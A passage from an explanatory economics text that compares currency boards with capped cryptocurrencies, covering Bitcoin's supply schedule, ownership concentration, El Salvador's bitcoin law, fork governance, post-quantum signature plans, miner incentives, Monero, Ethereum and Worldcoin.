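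Reserves and public debt probably mattered more. Hong Kong's government had almost no debt and held foreign reserves worth several times its monetary base, so it could cover a deficit and buy HK$118 billion of shares without borrowing. Argentina's government needed foreign loans to pay its bills and repay old debts. When lenders lost confidence, it was short of dollars, which depositors also wanted. In *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina*, Takagi, Cohen and colleagues (2004) blamed Argentine governments for failing to correct their policies in time, above all budgets that were inconsistent with the fixed exchange rate. They also criticised the IMF for supporting those policies for too long.

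Hong Kong's government also faced less electoral pressure than Argentina's. Voters could not remove the officials who ran the dollar link, and those officials kept it through five years of deflation. Argentina's governing coalition lost congressional elections in October 2001 and was out of office within ten weeks.

The cases of Hong Kong and Argentina aren't enough to determine which of these differences was decisive, but Estonia and Lithuania provide some evidence. Both were democracies with currency boards, and both kept their exchange rates fixed in 2009, when their output fell by more than 14 percent and many employers cut pay. Both had low public debt, and Estonia's was below 10 percent of GDP. This suggests that voters can accept a severe adjustment when their government is solvent. Unlike Argentina's government, both governments also wanted to adopt the euro, and a stable exchange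 rate would help them qualify.

Estonia adopted the euro in 2011 and Lithuania in 2015. Bulgaria set up its board in 1997, after a banking crisis and very high inflation, and adopted the euro in January 2026. All three ended their boards by replacing their currencies at the existing fixed rate. Bulgaria converted wages, deposits and mortgages alike at 1.95583 leva to the euro. Unlike in Argentina, therefore, neither debtors nor creditors gained at the other's expense. The European Central Bank now decides how much money to create for all three countries, and it aims for inflation of 2 percent.

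## Bitcoin's 21 million cap: a fixed schedule and an unequal starting distribution

The currency boards in Hong Kong and Argentina depended on officials who managed reserves and could revise the rules. Bitcoin has neither reserves nor a central issuer. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, released the software in January 2009. The computers that run it reject any transaction record that creates more coins than the schedule allows, though their users could in principle agree to change the schedule.

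### How the schedule adds up to 21 million

The Bitcoin network records transactions in batches called blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a numerical puzzle, and the winner collects a reward in new coins. These rewards are the only source of new bitcoins. The reward began at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years at one block every ten minutes. The total is therefore:

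210,000 × 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 210,000 × 50 × 2 = 21,000,000

| Period | Reward per block | New coins | Total at end of period | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–12 | 50 | 10,500,000 | 10,500,000 | 50 percent |
| 2012–16 | 25 | 5,250,000 | 15,750,000 | 75 percent |
| 2016–20 | 12.5 | 2,625,000 | 18,375,000 | 87.5 percent |
| 2020–24 | 6.25 | 1,312,500 | 19,687,500 | 93.8 percent |
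| 2024–28 | 3.125 | 656,250 | 20,343,750 | 96.9 percent |

The rewards will keep halving until they fall below the smallest unit, a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, around 2140. After that, miners will depend on transaction fees. About 20.1 million coins existed in early December 2026. Miners add roughly 164,000 a year, or 0.8 percent, and that rate will halve in 2028. Gold mines add 1.5 to 2 percent a year to the gold already mined.

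Gold and Bitcoin differ more in how their supply responds to price. In the late nineteenth century, falling prices for goods made gold more valuable, which eventually drew out more of it, but Bitcoin's software prevents this response. If bitcoin's price doubles and miners install twice as many machines, blocks at first arrive every five minutes instead of every ten. But the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, so after about a week it makes the puzzle twice as hard. Miners then spend twice as much on machines and electricity to produce the same number of coins.

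### Why changes in demand go into the price

The price of a bitcoin equals the total value that people want to hold in bitcoin divided by the number of coins. If the supply grows by e percent whenever the price rises by 1 percent, and people want to hold d times as much value as before, the price is multiplied by:

d^(1/(1 + e))

If demand doubles and the price elasticity of supply, e, is 1, supply and price both rise by 41 percent. Bitcoin's e is zero, so its price doubles. If demand halves, the price halves too, because nobody has promised to buy back unwanted coins. A currency board does make that promise for its notes.

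Demand for Bitcoin is also unusually changeable, because most owners hold it as an investment and its value to them depends on what later buyers will pay. The price peaked above $126,000 in October 2025 and had fallen to $56,085 by November 20, 2026 (Slashdot, *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022*, 2026). On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. Bitcoin dropped about 13 percent the next day, to a low of $50,926 (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). It reached a low of about $48,300 on December 4 (Faisal, *Bitcoin Crashes Below $50,000 for the First Time Since August 2024*, 2026).

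The price had fallen by 62 percent in 14 months, while the number of coins grew by about 1 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from lower demand, and some of that drop in demand may be temporary. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which argued before the NSA's warning that the findings published by the AI company Anthropic did not affect the signatures Bitcoin uses today.

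### Why few people set wages, debts or prices in bitcoin

A worker paid 0.05 bitcoins a month would have earned the equivalent of $6,300 at the October 2025 peak and $2,415 on December 4, 2026. Rent and groceries would have cost about the same in dollars on both dates. When bitcoin's price was rising, an employer with sales in dollars would have needed more dollars to pay the same bitcoin wage.

Debts in bitcoin are even riskier. Someone who borrowed a coin in November 2022, when it cost about $16,000, and still owed it at the peak would have needed almost eight times as many dollars to repay it, before interest. By comparison, the deflation of the greenback era raised the real value of a ten-year debt by 43 percent.

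Shops that accept bitcoin usually set their prices in dollars or another national currency and convert them at payment. That makes sense for each shop as long as its suppliers, landlord and employees expect dollars and the government collects taxes in them. Since few people owe bitcoin, swings in its price have caused much smaller transfers between debtors and creditors than the deflation of the 1930s did. If people wrote mortgages and wage contracts in bitcoin, the same swings would do far more damage.

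### Who holds the coins

Half of all bitcoins that will ever exist went to miners before the end of November 2012, when a coin cost about $12. Few people had heard of Bitcoin, and mining it with a home computer cost little in the first two years. Early miners who kept their coins therefore received almost all the seigniorage on them. Miners today receive new coins worth about $8 billion a year at the early December price, but they compete much harder and spend much of that on equipment and electricity, as gold miners do.

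The best-known estimate of who owns bitcoin covers holdings at the end of 2020, when about 18.6 million coins existed. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), by the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, attributed 5.5 million of them to exchanges and other intermediaries and 8.5 million to individual investors. The 1,000 largest individual investors held about 3 million coins, and the 10,000 largest held about 5 million, or 27 percent of all coins in existence.

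The blockchain, Bitcoin's public transaction record, lists addresses and balances but no names, so Makarov and Schoar had to infer which addresses belonged together. Wallet software often creates a new address for each payment, so one person may have hundreds. If a single payment draws on two addresses, the same owner probably controls both. Researchers use such links to group addresses, then identify some groups by matching them to known exchanges. An owner who never spends from two addresses together can still be counted as two people. Makarov and Schoar counted some 20,000 addresses from Bitcoin's earliest days as separate people, although many researchers think most of the coins in them belong to Nakamoto. Their estimate therefore probably understates concentration among individuals.

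Custodians, companies that hold coins for customers, create the opposite problem. An exchange address with 200,000 coins may appear to belong to one rich owner but hold the savings of ten million people, an average of 0.02 coins each. Only the exchange knows how unequally the coins are divided among its customers. Those customers also own a claim on the exchange, not the coins themselves. When the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, it had only 0.1 percent of the bitcoins its customers thought it held. The cap limits how many coins exist, but it cannot stop a company from promising more coins than it has.

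Lost coins complicate the estimates further. Anyone who loses the secret key to an address can never spend its coins, but they still appear in the public record. In 2020 the analysis company Chainalysis estimated that 3.7 million coins had not moved for at least five years and were probably lost. If so, only about 16.4 million of today's 20.1 million coins can still be used. Each loss makes the remaining coins scarcer, which benefits other holders in proportion to what they own.

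Bitcoin ownership has changed since 2020, partly because investment funds and companies have bought large amounts. In January 2024, US regulators approved funds that hold bitcoin directly. By November 2025, the company Strategy held about 650,000 coins, paid for by selling shares and borrowing. These purchases spread ownership among fund investors and shareholders, but people with few savings own little of these funds or companies.

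*Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) used downloads of exchange apps in 95 countries to estimate when people bought. It calculated that about three-quarters of users had probably lost money, because most joined after the price had risen. The largest holders tended to sell when small investors were buying. The estimate is rough because it assumes that new users bought a fixed amount each month, but it fits the pattern of early holders gaining at the expense of later ones.

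### El Salvador's legal tender law

On September 7, 2021, El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it had used since 2001. The law required businesses to accept bitcoin if they had the technology to do so. President Nayib Bukele's government hoped to attract investment, bring people without bank accounts into the financial system and make it cheaper for Salvadorans abroad to send money home. *Bitcóin en El Salvador* (Ayala, 2026) cites an IMF estimate that cheaper remittances could save migrants in the United States about $54 million a year.

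The government also gave $30 in bitcoin to every adult who downloaded its payment app, Chivo. Bukele claimed 2.1 million users by the end of that month, according to EFE's *El Salvador cumple 5 años de adopción del bitcóin* (2026). Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households in early 2022 for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* and found that more than 60 percent of those who downloaded Chivo made no transactions after spending the bonus. A bitcoin cost about $47,000 when the law took effect and about the same on December 4, 2026, so someone who kept the bonus would have had about $30 on that date.

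Everyday use was low and declined. CriptoNoticias reports that just over 10 percent of Salvadorans in a Central American University survey had used bitcoin in 2023. In 2024, 8.1 percent paid with it, an average of 14 times that year, according to ensegundos.do (2025).

The IMF (2024) announced an agreement on a $1.4 billion loan that December, on condition that El Salvador scale back the project. Businesses would be free to refuse bitcoin, people would pay taxes only in dollars, and the state would limit its purchases and gradually withdraw from Chivo. The legislature changed the law in January 2025, and the IMF (2025) approved the loan the following month. BBC News Mundo's *¿Qué pasó con el experimento de Bukele de convertir a El Salvador* (2026) attributes the retreat to public apathy as well as pressure from the IMF.

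Little bitcoin use remained in El Salvador by 2026. Bitcoin accounted for only 0.7 percent of the remittances Salvadorans received in the first seven months of the year ($41 million of $5.9 billion), according to *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years* (Muth, 2026). A private operator now controls the Chivo wallet, although the government keeps a minority stake and looks after customers' coins.

The government's holdings have nevertheless continued to grow. After the IMF agreement, its website kept listing one new bitcoin a day. In July 2025 the IMF said the government was only moving coins between its own accounts, but Muth reports that it now attributes the additions to private donations. Alas (2026), in *El Salvador suma 7,740 bitcoines*, put the reserve at 7,740 coins. In early September, when bitcoin traded at about $80,000, the reserve was worth about $620 million. The reported gain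 of $167 million implies that it cost about $453 million. At $48,300 a coin it would be worth $374 million, a loss of about $80 million. Taxpayers would bear less of that loss if donors did supply some of the coins.

El Salvador only partly tested bitcoin as a country's money, because people could keep using dollars and almost all did. The law could require shops to accept bitcoin, but it gave workers and firms little reason to set wages or prices in it.

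### The case for Bitcoin as money for an AI economy

Jeff Booth, a Canadian technology entrepreneur, argues in *The Price of Tomorrow* (2020) that technology naturally makes goods cheaper, but that central banks expand money and credit to keep prices rising, which prevents people from benefiting. Booth and other supporters of Bitcoin see capped money as the remedy. If AI makes output grow quickly and nobody can create more money, prices fall and every coin buys more. No government has to collect a tax or decide who deserves help, and no AI company or state can create new money for itself. Anyone with a phone can own a small fraction of a coin.

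Parts of this argument are sound. Poorer households tend to hold a larger share of their wealth in cash and bank deposits than richer ones do, so falling prices would help them and inflation can hurt them badly. New money also doesn't automatically reach the people who need it most.

But these benefits depend on people setting prices in Bitcoin. At present, Bitcoin is an investment priced in dollars, and nothing ties that price to economic output. The price fell in late 2026 during rapid progress in AI, partly because people feared what AI might do to cryptography.

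A switch to Bitcoin would also bring present owners a huge one-time gain. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If people wanted to hold bitcoin worth 20 percent of that, as in the 100-basket example, the coins would be worth $24 trillion, or about $1.2 million each. At $48,300 each, they are worth about $1 trillion. The extra $23 trillion would go to people who already owned coins, and everyone else would have to give up goods or other assets to get the money they needed. If the 10,000 investors in Makarov and Schoar's study still held their 5 million coins, their holdings would be worth $6 trillion, an average of $600 million per investor.

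Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf, economists at the European Central Bank, make a similar objection in *The Distributional Consequences of Bitcoin* (2024). They argue that a rising bitcoin price does not make the economy more productive, so early holders can consume more only if others consume less. The objection applies most clearly to the gains holders make as more people adopt Bitcoin. If Bitcoin became the main money, holders could then gain from economic growth without making anyone else poorer than before, but those gains would still be proportional to their holdings.

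### A worker with no coins and a falling wage

Nineteenth-century workers gained from falling prices because their money wages fell only slightly. If AI replaces workers, wages could fall faster than prices.

Suppose Bitcoin is the only money, total spending is constant and output grows by 30 percent a year. A worker owns no coins and earns 0.01 bitcoins a year, enough for 100 baskets of goods. As AI takes over more of the work, the wage falls by 40 percent a year. A neighbour does not work but owns 0.1 bitcoins and, for simplicity, spends none of it.

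| Year | Price level | Wage in bitcoins | Baskets the wage can buy | Baskets the neighbour's coins can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 77 | 0.0060 | 78 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 59 | 0.0036 | 61 | 1,690 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.0022 | 47 | 2,197 |

Prices more than halve in three years, but the worker can buy less than half as much as before. If every wage followed this path and employment did not change, the labour share would fall from 60 percent to 13 percent. A worker without savings becomes poorer whenever wages fall by a larger percentage than prices. At 3 percent growth, a yearly wage cut of more than 2.9 percent would make that worker poorer.

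Debt makes the worker's position worse. A debt of 0.005 bitcoins, equal to half a year's pay at the start, would equal more than two years' pay three years later, even without interest. If the worker lost the job and had no money, no fall in prices would make the basket affordable.

The worker could save some of the first year's pay, but a tenth of it would buy only 22 baskets by the third year. Dividing the coins equally would help more, though not by much at today's prices. Sharing all 20.1 million bitcoins among 8.3 billion people would give each person 0.0024 coins, worth about $117. Even that would require present owners to give up most of their coins.

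## Who can change a cryptocurrency's supply rule: Bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum

Bitcoin's cap of 21 million coins is a few lines of code in software that thousands of people run. They can replace that software whenever they like, so the cap lasts only as long as enough of them keep it. Monero and Ethereum, two other large cryptocurrencies, work the same way but have different supply rules. Monero creates new coins forever, and Ethereum's rule has changed several times.

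### Five groups and two kinds of fork

A node is a computer that stores the blockchain and checks every new block. Most Bitcoin nodes run a program called Bitcoin Core. A handful of developers maintain it, and it does not update automatically.

| Group | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Write new versions of the software | Nobody has to install them |
| Miners | Choose which payments to include and which chain of blocks to extend | Nodes ignore blocks that break their rules |
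| Node operators | Reject invalid blocks | A node has little influence if nobody relies on it for payments |
| Exchanges | Decide which version trades under the name bitcoin | Customers can move their coins elsewhere |
| Holders | Sell coins of a version they dislike | Their influence depends on how much they own |

A fork is a change to the rules, and it can split the network if some users refuse it. A soft fork tightens the rules, so older software still accepts every new block. A hard fork loosens them and permits blocks that older software rejects.

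In 2028 Bitcoin's reward for each block will fall from 3.125 coins to 1.5625. If most miners then agreed to take only one coin and to reject blocks that paid more, nodes running the old software would still accept their blocks. Nodes follow the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, so this change, called a soft fork, would leave the whole network with fewer coins. If miners instead kept paying themselves 3.125 coins, nodes running the old software would reject those blocks, however many miners took part. Raising the cap therefore requires a hard fork, in which everyone who wants to accept the extra coins has to install new software.

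Users who refuse a hard fork would keep the 21 million cap, but they could be left on a slow network that few others use. If 90 percent of miners left for the new version, those who stayed would find a block about every 100 minutes instead of every ten. The software adjusts the difficulty of mining only every 2,016 blocks, so the delays could last up to 140 days.

### The 2010 bug: 184 billion coins in one transaction

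On August 15, 2010, someone created more than 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction, when only about 3.7 million existed, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. The software checked that a transaction did not pay out more than it took in, but it could not store amounts above about 92.2 billion coins. The transaction paid just under that limit to each of two addresses. The total was too large to store and wrapped around to slightly below zero, so the transaction passed the check.

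Nakamoto published a corrected version of the Bitcoin software within five hours. It only added restrictions, so it was a soft fork. Bitcoin Institute's *The day 184 billion BTC was minted* (2010) explains that upgraded miners only had to build a longer chain without the bad transaction. Older nodes would then switch to that chain, so the miners did not have to persuade every node operator.

Two or three hours after releasing the fix, Nakamoto wrote in *Re: overflow bug SERIOUS* that the upgraded miners probably already had more computing power than the rest. Nakamoto later reported that their chain had overtaken the bad one around block 74,689, about 50 blocks after the bug. Miners on the abandoned chain lost about 2,500 coins in rewards, worth less than $200 at the time.

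The repair was quick because very few people controlled the code and hardly anyone wanted to keep the extra coins. Neither was true when users later disagreed about what Bitcoin was for.

### The block size dispute, 2015 to 2017

Nakamoto had also limited each block to one megabyte, enough for roughly 2,000 payments. By 2015 blocks were filling up. Some developers and many companies wanted larger blocks so Bitcoin could handle more payments at low fees. Their opponents feared that larger blocks would make nodes too expensive for ordinary users to run, leaving a few companies to check that blocks followed the rules, including the supply cap.

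Raising the limit required a hard fork. In August 2015 the developers Gavin Andresen and Mike Hearn released Bitcoin XT, a version that would allow eight-megabyte blocks if 75 percent of recent blocks signalled support, but support stayed far below that threshold. The Bitcoin Core developers instead proposed a soft fork called SegWit, which roughly doubled capacity by moving signatures to a part of the block that older nodes do not count. SegWit needed support from 95 percent of blocks, but only about a third signalled it in early 2017.

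In May 2017, 58 companies announced the New York Agreement, a compromise to activate SegWit and then double the basic block size by a hard fork. The signatories included miners with 83 percent of Bitcoin's computing power. Meanwhile, some node operators announced that from August 1 they would reject any block that did not signal support for SegWit. Miners began signalling in time, and SegWit took effect on August 24. People who took part still disagree about whether the agreement or the node operators' threat persuaded the miners.

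The hard fork would have loosened one rule, but it failed despite support from miners with more than four-fifths of mining power and many of the largest companies. Many developers and users opposed it, futures traders valued its coins well below ordinary bitcoins, and its organisers cancelled it in November. A proposal to raise the cap would probably meet even more resistance, because it would dilute every holder's coins.

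Supporters of larger blocks had already started their own version, Bitcoin Cash, on August 1. Bitcoin owners received one Bitcoin Cash coin for each bitcoin they held on that date, and the new currency has its own cap of 21 million. Copying the software can therefore create any number of capped coins, but it doesn't create demand for them. On December 8, 2026, Bitcoin Cash traded at $185, about 0.4 percent of bitcoin's price of about $47,200, according to prices shown with *Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade* (Shen, 2026).

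### Quantum-safe signatures and coins that do not move

A bitcoin owner authorises a payment with a digital signature, which only someone with the right secret key should be able to make. A large enough quantum computer could calculate that key from the matching public key. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public keys for more than 34 percent of all bitcoins, or about 6.8 million coins, were visible on the blockchain by March 2026.

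AI made the problem more urgent in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which underlies several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that outside cryptographers considered it no threat to cryptography in use. Bitcoin's current signatures use elliptic curves, not lattices.

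Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning that did concern systems in use, and bitcoin's price then fell sharply. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies nevertheless saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 3, the US standards agency NIST also told organisations to switch to quantum-resistant methods faster and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones.

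None of the agencies named the affected algorithms, but the NSA told operators to flag elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. According to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that two common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. If Valsorda is right, Bitcoin could also be at risk because it uses another 256-bit curve. The NSA has not confirmed his inference.

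Nine Bitcoin developers made new signatures their top priority the day after the warning. Their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. The developers had no inside information and knew of no concrete attack, and they left adoption to Bitcoin's users. By December 8 developers had described a design. Shen reports that it is built around a signature scheme called SHRINCS, with the P-521 curve as an option. SHRINCS uses hash functions instead of lattices, so the attack Anthropic published does not affect it. P-521 might help if ordinary computers can break 256-bit curves, but a large quantum computer could break it too.

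Developers can add new signatures by soft fork, and owners can then move their coins to new addresses. Deciding what to do about coins that nobody moves is harder. Some owners have lost their keys or died. About 1.1 million coins linked to Nakamoto sit in early addresses with exposed public keys, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026). Those coins were worth about $52 billion on December 8.

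Lopp and colleagues propose restricting these coins by soft fork, in two phases. About three years after the plan takes effect, nobody could send coins to old addresses. Two years later, owners could no longer spend coins with the old signatures unless they gave extra proof of ownership. Many wallets calculate their keys from a secret seed, which a thief who worked out one key would still not know. Owners could therefore identify themselves by proving they know the seed, without revealing it.

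This rescue would not work for the earliest addresses, including those linked to Nakamoto, because a thief could calculate any secret their owners know. Lopp and colleagues support a separate limit on how quickly anyone can spend those coins. *BIP draft* (2025) records the review of the first version of their plan, which has since become milder. A later revision, *Corrections to BIP-0361 on rescue protocols*, set out how real owners could recover their coins.

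Supporters of restrictions argue that doing nothing also redistributes wealth. The first person able to break the signatures could take millions of coins, and selling them would lower the price for everyone else. If coins stay frozen, the remaining holders gain instead, as they do when someone loses a key. Opponents object that a coin is supposed to belong to whoever has its key, and that freezing some coins makes it easier to freeze others later. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, rejects a freeze.

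The timetable is another weakness. If the plan took effect in 2028, thieves could use the old signatures until 2033. Lopp and colleagues themselves cite estimates that a quantum computer able to break them could arrive between 2027 and 2030. An attack that runs on ordinary computers might leave even less time.

Freezing coins is a soft fork, so a majority of miners could impose it on node operators who never upgraded. Miners cannot use a soft fork to create coins beyond the cap. Bitcoin's design therefore protects holders from dilution better than from confiscation.

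### Who pays miners when the new coins run out

Miners make Bitcoin hard to attack. Anyone who controls more computing power than all other miners together can replace recent blocks and take back payments they have already made. An attacker could send an exchange 10,000 bitcoins, withdraw dollars, and then build a longer chain in which the transfer never happened. Miners are paid mostly in new coins for preventing this, but that reward halves about every four years, and transaction fees will eventually have to replace it.

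Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues argued in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (2016) that fees are a worse incentive than new coins, even if they add up to the same amount. Suppose a miner has just collected $10,000 in fees, and only $1,000 in new fees is waiting. The next miner can add a block and earn $1,000, or try to replace the last block, taking $6,000 of its fees and leaving $4,000 for whoever builds on the replacement. That $4,000 gives other miners a reason to accept the replacement. If many miners do this, payments take longer to become final. Miners might also switch off their machines after each block until enough fees have built up to cover their electricity.

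In the model, every block has room for all waiting payments. If there is always a queue, the next block is worth almost as much as the last one, so a miner gains little by replacing a block. Many wallets also mark new payments so that miners can't put them into replacements for earlier blocks. These defences work best when blocks are full, and fees can be very uneven. One block in April 2024 carried more than 37 bitcoins in fees because traders were rushing to create new tokens.

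Eric Budish made a more general argument in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). Miners keep joining until their costs roughly equal their pay. If pay is p per block, matching all their computing power for t blocks costs about p × t. An attack that would gain V is therefore unprofitable only if:

p × t > V

At $47,200 a coin, the reward is worth about $147,500 per block. A two-hour attack lasts about 12 blocks and would cost $1.8 million if the attacker could rent the machines, and less if the attacker collected the block rewards. Deterring a $1 billion theft would require paying miners about $83 million per block, or $4.4 trillion a year, which is more than four times the value of all bitcoins.

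In practice, nobody can rent that much equipment. Bitcoin mining runs on specialised chips with few other uses, so an attacker would have to buy them and would lose money if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. If machines bought for $10 billion lost half their value, the attack would cost $5 billion. Budish accepts this reply but points out that it relies on a successful attack causing a collapse, which a hostile government or an investor who had bet on a fall in the price might want. Exchanges can also wait longer before paying out large sums, and a victim could rent computing power to restore the original chain.

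Fees are far too low to replace new coins as miners' pay. Basis Desk's *NSA Urges Fast-Track to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) shows that on December 2, 2026, the fee for the fastest payments was two satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per unit of block space. At that rate, a full block of about a million units would earn 0.02 bitcoins in fees, less than 1 percent of the 3.125-coin reward. The fee for a typical payment would be roughly 15 cents. For fees alone to match miners' current pay, each payment in a block of 4,000 would need a fee of about $37.

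Rapid economic growth could make up for the halvings, but only if people used bitcoin as ordinary money. With 30 percent growth a year and constant total spending, a coin's purchasing power would rise 2.9-fold in four years, so half as many new coins would buy 43 percent more. Growth of 19 percent a year would be enough to offset a halving. But the wealth an attacker could steal would also grow, and the reward would still halve relative to the value of all coins.

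How miners are paid also affects who bears the cost. New coins dilute all holders in proportion to what they own. Fees fall on people who make payments and depend on the block space a payment uses rather than its value, so someone sending $20 can pay as much as someone sending $20 million. Raising the cap would shift the cost to holders but would need a hard fork. A soft fork could do something similar by requiring owners to pay miners a fee that grows with the age of their coins. The total would stay at 21 million, but inactive holders would lose some of their coins.

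### Monero's permanent reward

Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, has never had a supply cap. Its developers decided in 2014 that the reward for mining a block would fall to 0.6 coins and stay there. It reached that level in June 2022. At one block every two minutes, miners receive about 158,000 new coins a year, or 0.8 percent of the supply in 2026. A holder with $10,000 in Monero loses about $84 a year to dilution.

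That percentage shrinks as the supply grows, and the usable supply may eventually stop growing because, as the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd pointed out in 2022, people continually lose coins. If they lose 0.5 percent of all Monero each year, losses match the 158,000 new coins issued annually once about 32 million exist (158,000/0.005). A permanent reward can therefore give miners an income while the supply stays roughly constant.

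A fixed number of new coins gives miners a predictable income in coins, but the value of that income depends on the coin's price, so it isn't guaranteed to be large enough to keep the network secure. In August 2025 a mining pool called Qubic gathered enough computing power to replace some of Monero's recent blocks, and the following month an 18-block stretch was lost to a competing chain.

### Ethereum's changing issuance

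Ethereum has no cap, and its users have accepted several hard forks that changed the supply of its coin, ether.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Miners receive 5 ether per block |
| October 2017 | The reward falls to 3 ether |
| February 2019 | The reward falls to 2 ether |
| August 2021 | The software starts destroying most transaction fees |
| September 2022 | Validators replace miners, and the creation of new ether falls by about 90 percent |

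Ethereum's early software contained a timer that gradually made mining slower. Developers repeatedly had to postpone it by hard fork, so users who refused every upgrade would have been left with an almost unusable network. Bitcoin has no such timer, so its users can keep the old rules without upgrading.

Validators are holders who lock up ether as a guarantee of good behaviour and receive new ether for checking transactions. Becoming one takes at least 32 ether, worth about $46,000 on December 8, 2026, though people with less can join a pool. Ethereum's switch from miners to validators in 2022 ended miners' income and gave the newly issued ether to people who already owned some. Some miners kept the old system going on a separate chain, but few people used it.

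Destroying ("burning") fees makes the remaining ether scarcer. Supporters called ether "ultra-sound money" even before burning began, because they expected its supply to shrink. After validators replaced miners, burning exceeded new issuance for much of the time until early 2024. In March 2024 an upgrade made transactions on connected networks much cheaper. Fees fell and the supply began to grow again, though nobody had voted to create more ether.

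Ethereum was burning almost no ether at the fee level Basis Desk showed on December 2, 2026. Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas, and each unit cost 0.11 billionths of an ether. Even if every block used 100 million units and the software burned the whole fee, fewer than 30,000 ether would disappear in a year. Validators were receiving about a million new ether a year in 2025.

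### When a fixed supply is the best one

Kiayias, Lazos and Schlegel asked how fast a cryptocurrency's supply should grow if the aim is to make its users as well off as possible. In *Would Friedman Burn your Tokens?* (Kiayias, Lazos and Schlegel, 2023), people need tokens to pay for a service but lose the interest they could have earned on other assets. They therefore hold too few. The solution is to let tokens gain value at the rate of interest on a safe investment, so that holding them costs nothing. If M is the number of tokens, γ the yearly growth in use and r the real interest rate, the best supply path is:

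M(this year) / M(last year) = (1 + γ) / (1 + r)

In this model, the total value of all tokens grows with use. If use grows by 30 percent and the supply by 23.8 percent, each token gains 5 percent in value.

| Growth in use | Real interest rate | Best change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 5 percent | −1.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 0 |
| 30 percent | 5 percent | +23.8 percent |
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 0 |

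A fixed supply is best only when use grows at exactly the rate of interest. Explosive growth might also raise interest rates, which would bring the best supply path closer to constant, but there is no reason to expect the two rates to match every year.

Shrinking the supply is harder than expanding it. Kiayias and colleagues show that burning fees can help when the network is congested and demand rises for some users more than others. When there is spare capacity, the extra cost discourages useful transactions, and leaving the supply alone is better. The model assumes that people earn and spend mostly in dollars, so it does not show which rule is best for an economy's main money. Someone would also have to supply the interest rate to the software, and whoever did so would have some control over the money supply.

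### Who had no say

A cryptocurrency's supply is fixed only in that changing it takes agreement among people who can refuse. That makes it harder to change than the supply of greenbacks, which a Treasury secretary could sometimes alter alone. Users who object to a change can also keep the old version, though it is worth only what other people will pay for it. The Supreme Court did not give holders of gold-clause bonds that choice in 1935.

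| Decision | Who shaped it | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the 2010 bug | Nakamoto and the miners who upgraded | Miners on the abandoned chain |
| Block size | Developers, miners, companies and active node operators | People making small payments, who faced average fees above $50 in December 2017 |
| Freezing old coins (undecided) | Developers, miners, exchanges and large holders | Owners who are unreachable, and heirs who do not know they own coins |
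| Monero's permanent reward | Developers and early users | People who bought later |
| Ethereum's issuance | Developers, node operators and large holders | Small holders whose coins sit on exchanges |

Later buyers could at least read the rules before buying. People who own no coins have no influence over these decisions, but if a cryptocurrency became the main money, the rules would affect their wages and debts too. By contrast, indebted American farmers were able to vote in the 1896 fight over silver, although they lost.

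## Worldcoin: a capped token handed out person by person

People who own no bitcoin gain nothing when it rises in value. Worldcoin is the largest attempt to avoid that problem, by giving a token with a capped supply to anyone who asks. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, founded it with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. The project launched its token, WLD, in July 2023 and renamed itself World in 2024.

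Blania and Altman (2023), in *Introducing Worldcoin*, described WLD as a currency people receive "simply for being human". They hoped the project would eventually show "a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone). They did not explain how money from AI would reach the network. WLD is not a share in OpenAI or any other AI company, so it is worth only what buyers will pay for it.

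### How people register

To stop people from claiming its token twice, Worldcoin photographs each person's irises with a device called an Orb. Software turns the iris pattern into a string of bits, the iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already registered. If none is too similar, the person receives a World ID, a digital credential stored on their phone. The phone can then prove that its owner is registered without revealing which registered person they are.

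The system checks each newcomer's code against everyone else's, so wrongful rejections become more likely as the network grows. If two different people's codes match by accident with probability p, and N people have registered, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is roughly N × p. If p were one in a trillion, the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 56,000 with 18 million people registered, and one in 125 with 8 billion.

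The scan also can't ensure that the person who registered keeps the account. In May 2023, dealers were charging $30 or less for accounts that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had verified.

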